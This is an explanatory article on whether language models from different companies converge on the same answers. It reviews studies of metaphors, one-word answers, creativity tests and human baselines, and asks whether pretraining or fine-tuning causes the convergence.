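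The scale has no value for 25 writers who really are different, and neither side has measured one. Such writers might also produce the occasional near-identical motto or tip, and the method deliberately looks for the most similar answers in the pool. A count of eight is a sign of convergence if varied writers would typically give three, but not if they would also give eight.

### Sampling, training and the revised paper

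Jiang and colleagues had also concluded that developers need to change how they train models if they want more varied answers. Their main evidence was that answers stayed similar under min-p, a sampling method that discards tokens much less likely than the top candidate. Discarding these tokens lets a user raise the temperature further before the text becomes incoherent. The researchers set the temperature to 2.0, and 61% of pairs still had a similarity above 0.8.

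The conclusion doesn't follow from that evidence, because the failure of one sampling method doesn't show that others would fail, and the study didn't show that any change in training would work better. Schaeffer, who led an earlier reanalysis of human ratings that min-p's inventors had collected, also disputes that min-p increases variety. Changing the prompt helped somewhat. Asking for metaphors from "a poet known for startling, unexpected imagery" cut the most common idea's share of classifiable answers from 48% to 34%, although the number of distinct ideas didn't clearly rise.

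Jiang and colleagues revised their paper on October 6, 2026, after the critique appeared. They now say that random pairs aren't a matched baseline, which concedes the critics' main objection to that comparison. They kept the river-and-weaver picture, and they still give no value for varied writers to compare with the count of about eight models. They do acknowledge in their limitations section that the picture may be too simple and that embeddings may miss some kinds of creative variation. The revision doesn't cite the critique, and they don't appear to have published a separate reply.

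### Is the river a machine's habit or a human one?

The Allen School's announcement opens by suggesting that ten people asked for a metaphor about time might give ten unique answers. The study did not test this, because it collected people's ratings of models' answers but not people's own answers to the same prompts.

This gap is especially large for the river, because people compared time to a river long before computers existed. Schaeffer and colleagues trace the image back to the Greek philosopher Heraclitus, and linguists have described how ordinary speech treats time as something that moves. A model trained on human writing might choose the river nearly every time because its training narrowed its choices or because people choose it too, and the 90% figure is consistent with both explanations.

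Suppose researchers asked a thousand people for a metaphor about time and 900 wrote about rivers. The models would then be reproducing human taste fairly accurately, and ordinary web text would be enough to explain why models from separate companies agree. If only 300 people chose the river, something in how the models were made must have turned a common image into a nearly universal one. Identical answers also need to be compared with human ones, since most English speakers would probably complete "as busy as a" with "bee" without consulting each other.

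The worry that models narrow human creativity depends on this comparison, since it assumes that people would have written something more varied without them. The simpler finding, that models from different developers used the river metaphor most of the time, holds regardless of what people would have written. A person who asks several of these models for a fresh metaphor will usually get the river again.

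Researchers with a good human sample would still have had to choose which people to include. Jiang and colleagues describe the comparison of time to a river as a Western-centric metaphor and worry that models will crowd out other traditions. Models could match the habits of English-speaking Americans exactly and still be far less varied than people around the world, so the choice of comparison group may affect whether models appear unusually alike.

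## Whether models are more alike than people are

People often give the same answers too. In 2004, the psychologists Van Overschelde, Rawson and Dunlosky published lists of the examples that American students gave for common categories. When asked for countries, 66% of the students named the United States first. They didn't copy from each other, so a high share for one answer isn't strange in itself.

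To compare people and models fairly, researchers should give both the same prompt, because small changes in wording can change the answers a lot. In Parikh's census, "diamond" made up 30% of the answers to "Name a gemstone", but 88% when a smaller panel of 44 models had to name "a precious stone". Each person and each model should also count once, so that one model repeating its own answer isn't mistaken for agreement between models. And people should answer without a chatbot's help, since chatbot-written answers would hide a real difference between people and models.

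### Naming a tree and picking a word

The census has 96 prompts. All but one have the form "Name a tree. Reply with one word only", and the last is "Pick a word", with the same instruction. Each model answered each prompt up to eight times, each time in a fresh conversation and at a requested temperature of 1.0. The 105 models, released over five years by more than twenty laboratories, gave 78,348 usable answers.

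In 28 of the 96 categories, a single answer made up at least 80% of the total. The Sahara was 99% of the answers for a desert, quartz 98% for a mineral and a hammer 95% for a tool. In the median category, the top answer had 58%. Some categories had no clear favourite, such as virtues, where honesty led with 23%.

The prompt "Pick a word" allows any English word, yet 372 of the 816 answers (46%) were "serendipity". The next most common, "apple", appeared 44 times. "Serendipity" made up 49% of the answers from the 87 models of the major laboratories and 28% from the other 18, which were mostly small or adapted by hobbyists, so obscure models don't explain its frequency.

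When models don't give the most common answer, they tend to give the same second one. Mustard made up 91% of the condiment answers that weren't ketchup, and Tesla made up 95% of the inventor answers that weren't Edison. But a few models can account for these shares. Of the 828 vegetable answers, 92% were carrot. Broccoli made up 83% of the remaining 66 or so, which is about 55 answers, and seven models that named broccoli every time could have produced them all.

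Asking for something unusual made the answers only a little more varied. When Parikh asked 44 models for "an unusual fruit", they named 12 different fruits, up from four with the ordinary prompt, but durian made up 44% of the answers and rambutan 34%.

Models don't seem to agree just because they favour common words. Parikh checked their answers against a list of word frequencies and found that in only 14 of the 96 categories was the winning answer also the most common word among those the models gave. "Potato" is about three times as common as "carrot" in ordinary text, yet only four of the 828 vegetable answers were "potato". "Serendipity" ranks 113th in frequency among the 122 words that models picked. Choosing among the models' own answers in proportion to word frequency would give the winners an average share of 12%, but their actual average was 63%.

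Word frequency still has some influence, since more common words tended to get more answers within a category. The test also counts every appearance of a word, but how often texts give carrots as an example of a vegetable may matter much more than how often they mention carrots. The models could therefore still have learned their usual answers from shared training text.

### The students of 2004

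For human answers, Parikh used the 2004 lists, in which students had written as many examples of each category as they could, and took the first example from each list. Twenty categories matched the census. On average, the top answer made up 69% of the models' answers and 36% of the students', and the models' answers were more concentrated in 18 of the 20 categories.

| Category and answer | Students | Models |
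|---|---|---|
| Tree: oak | 31% | 95% |
| Fruit: orange | 14% | 0.4% |
| Vegetable: tomato | 11% | 0.2% |
| Occupation: doctor | 33% | 32% |
| Country: United States | 66% | 0.2% |

Two students picked at random would both say "oak" about 10% of the time (0.31²), while two model answers picked at random would both be "oak" about 90% of the time (0.95²). The models agreed more than the students did in every category except occupations and countries. The students agreed on a country because they all lived in it, while the models spread their answers over Japan, France, Canada and others. Students from fifty countries would have agreed far less, so the human figure depends on which people were asked.

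Parikh also gave each model a single vote, for its most frequent answer, in the 14 categories with complete human figures. The top answer got 75% of the models' votes, compared with 34% of the students'. The effective number of answers was 2.2 for models and 8.9 for students.

Counting only each model's most common answer makes models look more uniform than they are. Suppose every model answers "oak" 60% of the time and "maple" 40%. Taking one random answer from each would give about 60% oak, but taking each model's most common answer would give 100%. A student's first answer is more like a random answer. The pooled figure of 69% avoids this problem because a model's expected share for "oak" is the same whether it answers once or eight times. The pooled figure is therefore safer, and it is still nearly twice the human one. Both methods still count related models separately, and 16 of the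 105 are GPT models from OpenAI.

Models and students had the same favourite in only five of the 14 categories, which may be the most informative result. If models simply gave the most popular human answer more often than people do, the favourites should usually match. But 92% of the models' votes went to an answer that at least one student had given, so models seem to pick from the ordinary human answers but often settle on different ones than these students did.

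The comparison has other weaknesses. A student starting a long list may give a different first word from one asked for a single word. For six categories, Parikh had to rerun the prompts with the original wording, and only on 44 models. The 20 shared categories also tend to have stronger favourites than the rest of the census. American students around 2004 are a narrow group, and a broader one would probably have given more varied answers, which would widen the gap. The age of the lists is an advantage in one way, because no student could have asked a chatbot.

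### Standard creativity tests

Wenger and Kenett tested people and models at about the same time, using three tasks. In the first, respondents had to list up to ten uses for an object, such as a fork or a pair of trousers. In the second, they were given a starting word and had to write the next word that came to mind, then the next, for about twenty words. In the third, they had to list ten unrelated words. The researchers joined each respondent's answers to a task into one text, embedded it, and measured its distance from other respondents' texts.

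| Task | Average distance between models | Average distance between people |
|---|---|---|
| Uses for an object | 0.459 | 0.738 |
| Chain of associations | 0.534 | 0.835 |
| Ten unrelated words | 0.665 | 0.819 |

The models were closer together than the people on every task. The main comparison used one model from each of seven companies, so unlike the census it doesn't count one developer many times, but it has only 21 pairs. Models from the same company may not be much more alike than models from different ones. Five Llama models, all from Meta, were on average 0.441 apart on an extended version of the first task, almost the same as the 0.445 between companies.

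Each model's list looks original on its own, so a reader would notice the overlap only by comparing lists. On a standard originality score, based on how far the suggested uses are from the object, models averaged 0.711 and people 0.696.

The first task was flawed because people had to write down "as many creative uses" as they could, while models were asked only for "uses". Models may have given more ordinary answers because nobody asked them to be creative. In one test, Wenger and Kenett used a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation) to demand bold, original answers and promise $200 for the highest score. This raised the distance between models from 0.459 to 0.576. They describe the effect of such prompts as slight, but this one closed about two fifths of the gap with people. The other two tasks used nearly the same wording for both groups, so the flaw can't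 explain those results.

Part of the gap could also come from models phrasing their suggestions the same way. When the researchers kept only one-word uses, the gap halved, with distances of 0.708 for models and 0.850 for people. They also compared their human participants with people tested before chatbots were common. The earlier group's answers were more varied on the first task and slightly less varied on the other two, so hidden chatbot use doesn't seem to have distorted the human figures much.

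The published version, Wenger and Kenett's *Large language models are homogeneously creative* (2026), reaches the same conclusion. Dolan's *Scientists tested the creativity of AI models* (2026) describes an added experiment in which higher temperatures made the answers more varied but soon turned them into gibberish.

In Duke University's *LLMs Are Different. LLMs Are the Same*, Wenger advises anyone who wants an original product to "bring together a diverse group of people to brainstorm". This advice goes a little further than the experiment, in which people worked alone. People who brainstorm together hear each other's ideas, so their answers may converge too. The results better support asking several people separately and comparing their lists.

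### Longer replies in thirteen languages

Most people ask chatbots for paragraphs rather than lists of words. Davey and colleagues compared full replies to 390 prompts in 13 languages, taken from OpenAssistant, a public collection of conversations written by volunteers. Their 23 models come from five families and all have openly available weights, so the study includes no GPT, Claude or Gemini model.

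Overall, different models' replies were more alike than different people's (0.750 against 0.657), and this held in 12 of the 13 languages. Of the 253 pairs of models, 245 were more similar than the average pair of people. The other eight pairs each included one of two very small models, whose replies in languages other than English often broke down into nonsense.

Basque was the exception, with human replies more alike than the models'. The models translate into Basque worse than into most of the other languages, so some of the variety in their Basque replies may come from mistakes. Davey and colleagues found more generally that the better a model handled a language, the more it repeated itself compared with people. They measured this using repeated replies from the same model, so it may not hold for similarity between different models.

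This study meets the requirement of one answer each, because averaging over every pair of replies from two models gives the same result, on average, as picking one reply from each at random. It also uses the same prompts for the models and the people. The larger problem is that the models' replies were much longer than the people's, and a long reply that covers most of a topic may resemble another long reply for that reason alone. The researchers ran a check with shortened replies, but it didn't cover similarity between different models.

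OpenAssistant is also a public dataset made for training chat models, and some of the 23 models may have been trained on it. If so, their training included these prompts with human answers, which could make their responses more alike on this test than on new prompts.

### Legal judgments and web search

The same pattern appears when the answer is a number, but with more exceptions. For *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, a team at Duke University asked 500 people and 26 models from six companies about 25 matters that the law might leave to judgment, such as how long a police traffic stop should take. The models and half of the people gave a "reasonable" amount, while the other half of the people gave an ideal one. Each model answered each question 20 times.

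Models almost always answered 24 when asked how many hours' notice a landlord should give before entering a flat. Their usual price for a permit to demonstrate in a park was $50, while people's answers varied widely. The spread of answers differed significantly between people and models on 20 of the 25 questions, but models didn't always have the narrower spread. The team lists the typical distance from the median answer for 22 questions. It was smaller for models on 13, larger for models on five, and the same for both groups on four. When the question was how many days a government may detain an immigrant before removal, the distance was 60 days for models and 8 for people. These figures pool all 20 answers from each model, so they combine disagreement between models with variation in each model's own answers.

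Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, compared models with the web instead of with people. They asked 27 models about 155 topics using 200 different prompts, split the replies into about 70 million claims and grouped claims with the same meaning. They calculated an effective number of claims for each topic, using the formula that Schaeffer and colleagues used for metaphors. The top Google results, up to 40 pages per topic, averaged 3,110 effective claims, and the highest-scoring model, GPT-5, averaged 2,621.

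Web search results were at least 18.7% more varied than GPT-5's replies. That makes GPT-5's replies about 16% less varied, although University of Copenhagen's *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026) gives this figure as 18.7% too. The result measures the range of only one model, while forty web pages usually have many authors. A fairer comparison would pool replies from several models, but Wright and colleagues didn't report one. They ran the searches in January 2026, when chatbots may have written some of the pages.

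### How much the human comparison settles

Nobody has yet given the prompts from *Artificial Hivemind* to a good sample of people, so that study still lacks a good human comparison. But the newer comparisons make it much harder to argue that models only look alike because everyone answers such prompts alike. Their flaws are mostly different, so it would be quite a coincidence if those flaws produced the same result. The census has an old and narrow human sample but doesn't need embeddings. Wenger and Kenett rely on an embedding model, but they tested people recently and gave people and models nearly the same instructions in two of their three tasks.

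Models from different companies very probably give more similar short answers than Americans do. The evidence is weaker for longer replies, and the size of the difference is largely unknown. A better study would ask a few hundred people and a few dozen models for one reply each, all of the same length, and count how often two replies share an idea.

Such a study could also show whether people compare time to a river as often as models do. The census gives a reason to doubt that they do, since models and students usually had different favourites even for simple categories.

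## Where models still differ, and whether they are growing more alike

Two models can write about the same subject in recognisably different words. In texts about diabetes, ChatGPT wrote "glucose" more than twice as often as "sugar", while Gemini did the reverse, according to figures from the linguist Karolina Rudnicka in Scientific American. This difference in vocabulary doesn't necessarily mean that the two models give different opinions.

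### Telling models apart

Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, trained a program to identify which model had written a reply. They gave the same prompts to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, and trained the program on 10,000 replies from each. On new replies, the program named the right model 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. The researchers themselves did much worse, getting only 60% to 70% right when choosing between two models, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU study shows large language models have distinctive styles*.

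A program can do so well because it combines many small habits. Suppose one model uses "and" 12 times in a typical 400-word reply and another uses it 10 times. The count varies by about three from one reply to the next, so a program using only that count would identify the right model only about 62% of the time. Using thirty unrelated habits of the same strength would raise that to about 95%, even if none of them affected what the reply proposes.

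To find out where the habits lie, Sun and colleagues altered the replies and trained the program again on each altered version.

| Version of the replies | Correct guesses |
|---|---|
| Original text | 97.1% |
| The same words in random order, without punctuation | 88.9% |
| Formatting alone, with the words blanked out | 73.1% |
| A paraphrase by another model | 91.4% |
| A Chinese translation | 91.8% |
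| A one-paragraph summary | 58.1% |

The classifier can achieve most of its accuracy from word choice alone. ChatGPT favoured "certainly" and "such as", for example, while Claude favoured "according to" and "based on". Sun and colleagues infer from the results for paraphrases and translations that the models also differ in meaning. That evidence is weaker than it looks, since a paraphrase usually keeps the order of the points and the level of detail. Summaries are a better test because they lose much of that, and the classifier's accuracy on them was still 58.1%, far above the 20% expected by chance.

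The same method can also show that two models are similar. When the researchers trained a program without any of Grok's replies and then tested it on some, it attributed 82.8% of them to ChatGPT. The program had to choose one of five other models, but an even split would have given ChatGPT only 20%.

Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026), in *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, repeated the exercise with eight newer models, each from a different family. About half of their 799 prompts came from Infinity-Chat, the collection used in *Artificial Hivemind*. Their program identified the model 81% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. They then paraphrased every reply with a language model, cut words from both ends, and removed all formatting, capitals and punctuation. The program was still right about 56% of the time.

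Its accuracy depended on how much freedom the prompt gave. On one set of prompts, it identified 95% of the replies that gave advice or an argument and 88% of the creative ones, but only 36% of those that rewrote text the user supplied. So the models' habits are clearest on open-ended prompts, where their shared ideas are also most surprising.

One part of this experiment helps explain how replies can have a high similarity score and still be easy to tell apart. The researchers gave the program only embeddings from text-embedding-3-small, the embedding model that Schaeffer and colleagues and Davey and colleagues used to measure similarity, and it identified the model that wrote each reply 66% of the time. They then subtracted the average embedding of all eight models' replies to a prompt from each reply's embedding. This removed what the replies had in common, such as their topic, and accuracy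 rose to 84%. The cosine similarity is high because of what the replies share, but the program can usually identify the model from the smaller part that remains.

Models from the same developer are harder to tell apart. In *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026), researchers let models write with almost no prompt. A program then identified the model family from the text 80.4% of the time, but the exact model only 49.6% of the time. Every family except DeepSeek favoured creative writing, and Qwen also often produced multiple-choice exam questions. Parikh found similarities within families even in one-word answers. For 56 of 93 models, the model with the most similar unusual answers came from the same family, compared with about 43 expected from the models' general tendency to avoid common answers.

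### Similar content, different presentation

*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, by Qiu and colleagues, applied 25 measures of meaning, wording, grammar, layout and style to 18 models' replies. Some of the measures record only whether a reply has a certain feature. For those, the table shows how often one reply had the feature and another reply to the same prompt did not.

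| Feature | Two replies from one model | Replies from two models |
|---|---|---|
| Headers | 8% | 40% |
| Lists | 7% | 16% |
| A stock opening, such as "That's a great question" | 7% | 32% |
| A stock closing, such as an offer of more help | 10% | 30% |

Switching models made replies about five times as likely to differ in their use of headers and tripled the typical difference in length, from about 500 characters to 1,500. But the average distance in meaning, measured by matching the replies sentence by sentence, rose by only about a fifth, from 0.263 to 0.321. A user who opens a second assistant will therefore notice changes in layout and manner much sooner than changes in substance.

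Fifteen of the 18 models are fairly small and have openly available weights, and the other three are low-cost versions of commercial models. The largest models may differ from each other in other ways.

Rudnicka and Juzek (2026) argue in *Beyond "AI Language"* that each model has an idiolect, linguists' term for one person's habits of expression. They took a 2024 collection of essays by six models on topics such as climate and maths anxiety, and gave the same prompts to six models in 2026. In the essays on health misinformation, Claude Haiku 4.5 used contractions such as "don't" about 30,600 times per million words, while GPT-5.4 Mini used them about 1,200 times. The habits also seem to be stable. When the researchers ran Mistral 7B, one of the older models, twice more, its word frequencies were close to those in the 2024 essays.

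In the same study, people's writing varied more from person to person than the models' writing did from model to model. The people were answering different prompts, so the comparison is rough. Still, it suggests that models can each have a recognisable voice and yet sound more alike than human writers do.

### Whether the distance is shrinking

Most of the models that wrote the 2026 essays used more direct words, such as "because", "truth" and "not", while the older models that wrote the 2024 essays more often used "individuals", "informed" and "promoting". This shared change alone doesn't mean that models are converging, because they can all change their style in the same way and still differ from each other as much as before.

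Four studies from 2026, including those by Qiu and colleagues and by Parikh, address convergence more directly. *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (Patel, Crossman and colleagues, 2026) compared models that different companies released at about the same time. *Mapping and Measuring the Behavioral Evolution of Large Language Models* (Qiao, Ding and Fan, 2026) measured how much each model's replies differed from those of every other model family. The findings seem to conflict, but the studies measured different things in different models.

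| Study | Models | Prompts | Replies per prompt | Trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues | 68, from March 2023 to July 2026 | Uses for 10 objects, and 100 everyday prompts | 1 | Closer |
| Qiao and colleagues | 32, from 2019 to 2026 | 10,000 benchmark questions | 1 | Closer |
| Qiu and colleagues | 15, from 2024 to 2026 | 279 everyday prompts | 30 | Mixed |
| Parikh | 58, in six product lines | 96 one-word prompts | Up to 8 | Closer in four lines |

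How much models from different companies have grown alike depends heavily on the type of prompt. On the Alternate Uses Task, which asks for original uses of an object such as a shoe or a hammer, Patel and colleagues found that the average embedding distance between companies fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40. On everyday prompts from Infinity-Chat, it fell only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32. They repeated the calculation 1,000 times, choosing at random which model would represent each family in each period, and the trend was downward every time. But every repeat used the same ten objects, so other objects might not show such a steep fall. The researchers also treated each model's whole list of uses as one text, so lists may score as closer just because they have become more alike in length or layout. The small decline on everyday prompts is probably a better guide to what most users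 would notice.

The result from Qiao and colleagues is weak evidence about open-ended prompts. They used tests of mathematics, general knowledge, programming and similar skills, where most questions have a right answer. If two models each get 60% of such questions right and their successes are unrelated, both are right on 36%. At 90% each, both are right on 81%. Better models would therefore give more similar answers even if they shared no preferences. The oldest model, GPT-2 from 2019, is by far the most distant from the rest, which makes the fitted decline in distance steeper.

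The sharpest apparent conflict is within a single study. Qiu and colleagues compared one model a year from each of five families with openly available weights (Gemma, Qwen, OLMo, GLM and Granite). Between 2024 and 2026, the embedding distance between families fell by 10.0%, in line with Patel and colleagues, but the distance rose by 9.6% when they matched the replies sentence by sentence. The models moved apart on 14 of the 21 measures that changed clearly.

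| Measure | Change in distance between models |
|---|---|
| Use of lists | −39.8% |
| Overall meaning (embeddings) | −10.0% |
| Shared runs of words (BLEU) | +1.2% |
| Meaning, sentence by sentence | +9.6% |
| Length | +31.5% |
| Variety of vocabulary | +78.0% |
| Stock closings | +169.0% |

These results are compatible because two replies can become more alike in theme while differing more in their specific points. Some of the rise in sentence-level distance may also come from length, since a longer reply has more sentences with no close match in a shorter one.

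The count of 14 out of 21 doesn't show that models are diverging overall, because it gives a greeting the same weight as the meaning of the whole reply. The raters in this study judged overall similarity mainly by meaning. The study also included only five models a year, so the figure for closings could change substantially if one developer dropped a stock closing. The researchers tested whether their results depended on the choice of prompts, but not whether they depended on the choice of models.

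### Closer to each other or just more repetitive?

Replies from two models can also become more alike because each model varies less, even if the models' typical replies stay equally far apart. For embeddings and cosine distance, the two effects add up exactly:

D_inter = (D_A + D_B) / 2 + G

D_inter is again the distance between models, here only two. D_A and D_B are the distances within each model, and G is half the squared distance between the two models' average vectors. Qiu and colleagues' average embedding distances were 0.176 between models and 0.101 within a model, which gives a G of 0.075. More than half of the distance between models therefore came from variation within each model.

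If the distance within each model fell to 0.080 while G stayed at 0.075, the distance between models would drop to 0.155. That is a drop of about 12%, slightly more than the 10% fall from 2024 to 2026. Something like this may well have happened, because newer models repeated themselves more on 17 of the 22 measures where self-similarity clearly changed. Patel and colleagues and Qiao and colleagues used only one reply per prompt, so they could not separate the two effects.

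If G shrinks, users gain less from consulting a second company's model. If models only become more repetitive, users gain less from asking the same model again, which makes switching to another one relatively more worthwhile.

Parikh's census has a similar complication, because its surprisal score is higher for less expected answers but also tends to be higher for models that vary their answers more (a correlation of 0.85). The score fell in four of the six product lines. It went from 2.06 bits for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to 1.24 for GPT-6.1 Sol, and from 2.11 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to 1.13 for Gemini 3.6 Flash. It also fell for Grok and Qwen, while DeepSeek's scores moved up and down.

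The Gemini figures compare a flagship with a faster, cheaper model, so they mix the effect of time with that of size. When Parikh compared flagships only with flagships and small models with small ones, the four declines remained, but the correlation between release order and score across the six lines went from −0.27 to −0.12, too weak to distinguish from chance. Size is a problem for the other studies too. Patel and colleagues did not control for it, and Qiu and colleagues could only choose the closest sizes available, such as a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters in 2024 and one with 12 billion in 2026.

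Reasoning before answering, which many recent models do by default, may also affect how similar models' answers are. Parikh tested 25 models that let users turn reasoning off, and 22 gave more conventional answers with their default settings. The average score was 1.54 bits by default and 2.10 with reasoning off. Part of the decline across releases could therefore come from this setting. Qiu and colleagues turned reasoning off where they could, so their comparison would miss any convergence that reasoning causes.

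The trend can reverse, as it did for some of Anthropic's Claude models. Claude scores fell from 2.29 bits for Claude 3 Haiku to 1.00 for Opus 4.5, the lowest of all 105 models in the census. Several later models moved back toward less common answers, including Fable 5 (1.76), Opus 5 (1.67) and Sonnet 5.5 (1.98). Others stayed conventional, such as Sonnet 5 (1.19) and Opus 5.5 (1.35), so even models of the same generation didn't all move in the same direction.

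## Whether the shared answers come from pretraining or post-training

Researchers have mostly blamed post-training for how alike chat models' answers are. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, argue that the similarity starts earlier, in pretraining. Applied to models from different companies, the argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Base models from different developers already favour the same answers.
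2. Fine-tuning brings out and strengthens these preferences but doesn't create new ones.
3. So the answers that models share come from pretraining.

If the shared answers come from pretraining, two companies could write their fine-tuning examples independently and their models could still use the same metaphor for time. A developer who wanted more varied answers would have to change pretraining, which is by far the most expensive stage.

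Even if both premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow from them alone, because post-training can change how often two models agree without adding any answers they didn't learn in pretraining. Suppose two base models each compare time to a river 40% of the time, a thief 35% and a weaver 25%. One reply from each will match about 35% of the time. If post-training moves both models to 90% for the river and 5% for each of the others, their replies will match about 82% of the time. If it instead moves one model to 90% for the river and the other to 90% for the thief, again with 5% for each of the others, they will match only about 9% of the time.

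Explaining the shared answers requires knowing where the possible answers come from, why a model mostly gives one of them, and why different models mostly give the same one.

### Where the possible answers come from

Base models are hard to test because they don't follow requests, so for the one-word census Parikh used the probabilities they gave to different answers. For each of the 96 categories, Parikh took the most popular answers from the 105 chat models, about six per category, and checked how probable each base model rated them relative to one another. The chat models' most popular answer ranked first in 56% to 68% of categories, depending on the base model, compared with 17% by chance. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) didn't raise this share, which for Olmo 3.1 32B was 68% both before and after.

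This is good evidence for the first premise, with two limits. The list contained only answers that chat models tend to give, so a base model whose top answer was some other tree would still count as agreeing if it ranked oak above maple. And in roughly a third or more of the categories, the base model ranked a different answer first, so pretraining doesn't always determine the top answer.

Fortier and colleagues sampled metaphors from three base models: Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, the Allen Institute's Olmo 3 7B and Alibaba's Qwen3 8B. When the prompt was just "Here is a metaphor about time: time is", the answers varied, and included a rubber band and a worm. When the researchers added "Sure! Happy to help." to the start of the prompt, as a chat assistant might say, the answers became much less varied. The table shows each model's most common image with that opening.

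| Topic | Llama 3.1 8B | Olmo 3 7B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | river, 87% | thief, 85% | thief, 76% |
| Nostalgia | time machine, 30% | blanket, 31% | ghost, 16% |
| Doubt | shadow, 51% | shadow, 30% | shadow, 37% |
| Language | bridge, 21% | bridge, 56% | bridge, 43% |
| Hope | light, 33% | candle, 29% | lighthouse, 34% |

All three models had the same favourite image for doubt and for language, and related favourites for hope. But for time, the best-known example of chat models agreeing, Llama and Olmo strongly preferred different images, and their answers could match at most about 24% of the time. The first premise is therefore true of only some prompts.

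A base model's most common answer also depends on the wording around the prompt. When the researchers put three well-known metaphors on other topics before the prompt, 82% of the answers about time used a river. With three less familiar metaphors, only 27% did, and most of the rest were spread over 26 other images. Describing a base model as having one preferred answer is therefore a little misleading, since it may favour many different answers depending on the context.

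Samanta, Holtzman and West (2026), in *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics*, describe fine-tuning as a choice among these preferences. They asked two base models for random numbers, such as a digit or a roll of a die, and started the reply in 100 different ways, from "According to my calculations, the number is" to "Yeet! The number is literally". The base models' most likely numbers varied a lot with the opening. After supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the opening hardly mattered, and the model's answers closely followed the distribution that one of the openings had already produced in the base model. Later training mostly shifted probability to the numbers that were already most likely in that distribution.

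The match is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers picked the opening after seeing the fine-tuned model's answers. With 100 patterns to choose from, one may well be close by luck. The researchers also found no good match when they asked for colour names or one-word metaphors about time, which are closer to the prompts in this debate.

### Whether fine-tuning can add a new answer

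Fortier and colleagues tested the second premise by planting metaphors in the fine-tuning data. They trained the Llama base model on 950 general examples and 30 metaphors about other topics, so that it learned the format without seeing an answer to any test prompt. The model still clearly favoured certain metaphors, such as a river for time and a photograph for nostalgia. On average, the most common metaphor made up 39% of the answers.

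They then added a single metaphor for each of the five topics. When the added metaphor was already the favourite, its average share rose to 69%, but when it was the sixth most common, it stayed rare, at 1% to 12%. For time, the sixth most common metaphor was a thief, which is ordinary, so oddness can't be the only reason that added metaphors failed to spread. Food metaphors, such as comparing time to a sandwich or nostalgia to a cupcake, also failed to spread, and they never appeared in a rerun that adjusted all of the model's weights.

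But a single copy is a weak test, since the model did learn to use the sandwich metaphor when the researchers repeated it five to seven times. Their conclusion that fine-tuning can amplify preferences but not introduce them is therefore too strong. A safer conclusion is that a new answer needs more repetition than a familiar one.

The amount of repetition in real fine-tuning is hard to estimate. Five to seven copies were about 0.5% to 0.7% of this small dataset, and training went through the set 14 times. Commercial datasets can contain millions of examples. If another chat model wrote many of them, the image it uses most could appear hundreds of times and still be a much smaller share of the total. The experiment doesn't show whether the number of copies or their share of the dataset matters more.

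Fine-tuning can also change a model's favourite answer without deliberately teaching it a new one. After Llama was trained on the format, its favourite images for time and doubt were the same as the base model's with the assistant-like opening. Its favourite for language changed from a bridge to a map, for nostalgia from a time machine to a photograph, and for hope from a light to a compass. Claude wrote the 30 format examples, so they may have hinted at what a chat model's metaphors sound like, even though they avoided the test topics.

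The word "serendipity" is the clearest case of an answer that seems to first appear with fine-tuning. Parikh asked several stages of Olmo 3.1 32B to pick a word, about 200 times each. The base model never said "serendipity" in 199 usable answers. After supervised fine-tuning, it was the most common answer, at 14%. Its share then fell to 7% after direct preference optimization (DPO) and 2% after reinforcement learning. Two smaller models did not produce it at any stage, in 50 tries each.

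Zero out of 199 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.5%, so the base model may have had the word as an unlikely option. A base model gives some probability to every word, so anything a fine-tuned model says was "already there" in a weak sense. The second premise is therefore informative only if it means that the answer was already likely, and here it wasn't.

Parikh searched Olmo's fine-tuning data for the word "serendipity" and found it in 395 of 2.15 million examples. In the part that teaches the model to use software tools, a made-up random-word tool returned "serendipity" 21 times, more often than any other word. These examples could plausibly have caused the change, but the search can't show that they did.

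These results suggest that most of the possible answers come from pretraining, at least for ordinary categories and metaphors, but they don't rule out fine-tuning adding some.

### What concentrates a model on one answer

Parikh also scored the stages of three open models against the 105 chat models. As before, lower scores (in bits) mean more conventional answers.

| Model | Base | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
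|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 5.88 | 2.44 | 2.18 | 2.15 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 5.82 | 3.74 | 3.36 | 3.26 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 8.69 | 5.62 | 5.75 | 5.92 |

SFT accounts for about 92% of the total fall for the larger Olmo model and 81% for the smaller one. Tülu 3 moved slightly away from the other models' answers after SFT. For Olmo 3.1 32B, the share of answers that matched the chat models' most common answer rose from 23% to 54% at SFT and ended at 57%.

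Some of this drop doesn't reflect a change in the model's preferences. A base model often fails to name a tree at all, and whatever stray word it gives is counted as a very unusual answer. Comparing the probabilities of the six or so popular answers in each category avoids this problem and shows a smaller shift. The favourite's average share of that probability rose from 44% to 58% in the larger Olmo model. SFT did concentrate the model on answers it already ranked highly, but the drop from 5.88 to 2.44 bits exaggerates how much.

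Longer answers also look alike early in post-training. Fortier and colleagues gave four models the 100 open-ended prompts from *Artificial Hivemind* after each stage and used embeddings to measure how similar each model's replies were to one another.

| Model | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.790 | 0.822 | 0.831 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.812 | 0.837 | 0.837 |
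| Tülu 3.1 8B | 0.706 | 0.802 | 0.807 |
| Tülu 3 70B | 0.732 | 0.819 | 0.815 |

The similarity was already high after SFT, before any preference training, and the prompts that produced the most uniform replies at that stage mostly still did at the end of training. For the two Tülu models, DPO also increased the similarity quite a lot. The table leaves out base models because they can't answer these prompts without special help, so it can't show whether SFT caused the similarity or revealed what was already there.

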